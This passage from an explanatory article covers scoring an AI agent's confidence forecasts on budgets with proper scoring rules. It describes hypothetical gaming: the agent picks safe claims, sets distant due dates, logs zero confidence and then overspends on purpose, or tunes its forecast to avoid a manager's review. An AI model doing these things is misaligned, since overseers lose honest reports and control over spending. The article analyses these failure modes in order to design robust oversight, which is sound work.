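| Confidence reasoning graphs | Full text of the run and another model | Only with the transcripts |
| Features from token probabilities | Token probabilities and at least 100 finished runs | No |
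| Probes | The model's internal states and finished runs | No |
| Brier rewards | The ability to train the model | No |

A planner who uses a commercial model through its provider can therefore choose from the first three rows. The graphs were built for judging completed tasks, so using one to judge a budget before work starts would be an experiment.

### Incentives created by scoring

Rewarding an agent for the Brier score of its logged confidence could teach it to pick safe claims. Lower scores are better, and an honest agent that gives a claim probability q expects a score of q × (1 − q). It expects 0.24 for a budget with a 60% chance of holding, but only about 0.01 for "the contractors will invoice in dollars" at 0.99. The agent could also give a doubtful claim a due date years away, so that the review happens before the claim can be checked. Selecting the agent version with the best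 score creates the same pressure, even without training.

Damani and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in training. If the reward depends only on calibration, a model can get the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score, but not with every proper scoring rule. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. With the Brier penalty, giving that answer with 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.3² = 0.09, which is more than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is about −0.31, so the deliberate error gets a higher reward.

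A proper scoring rule is the standard way to encourage honest estimates, because an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that report to an overseer, whatever private information the system has. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its expected score, and Lovén notes that other incentives can break the result. An agent that also gains when managers approve its plans has such an incentive.

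The reply also takes the claim and its outcome as given. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to McCarthy (1956), who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules don't deter forecasters from manipulating outcomes when they can. An agent that both forecasts and runs the migration could log a confidence of 0 that it will stay within $48,000, then overspend on purpose. Its Brier score would be a perfect 0, compared with an expected 0.24 for an honest 0.6. Chan also constructs a class of rules that avoids the problem in his model.

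The forecast can change the outcome even if the agent does nothing improper. For example, a budget might have a 60% chance of holding without a review and a 90% chance with one, and a manager might order a review whenever the logged confidence is below 0.85. If the agent logs 0.6, the review raises the true chance to 0.9. If it logs 0.9, nobody reviews the budget and the true chance is 0.6. No number the agent could log would be accurate, and it gets the best expected score by logging just under 0.85. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best-scoring report generally differs from the forecaster's belief when the forecast affects the outcome. It also shows that, for yes-or-no claims, some scoring rules can keep the two close if the forecast's influence is limited.

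Changing the procedure is easier than designing a new rule. The manager can fix the list of claims and due dates for every plan, so the agent supplies only the numbers, and someone else can carry out the work and record the outcomes. The claim can begin with "if nobody reviews this budget" to remove the effect of the review, but entries for reviewed budgets then have no outcome, so the manager has to leave a random few of the doubtful ones unreviewed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes competing forecasters as another solution, cites a proof by Chen and colleagues (2011) that this kind of randomisation can produce accurate conditional forecasts.

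If the manager skips one review in ten, she counts the outcome of each skipped review ten times, as Lotan and colleagues would. At a true chance of 0.6, a skipped review costs an average of $2,500 more than a completed one, or $250 when spread across all doubtful budgets. With only forty budgets, four or fewer would determine most of the score, so she would need several periods of entries before it was reliable enough to use.
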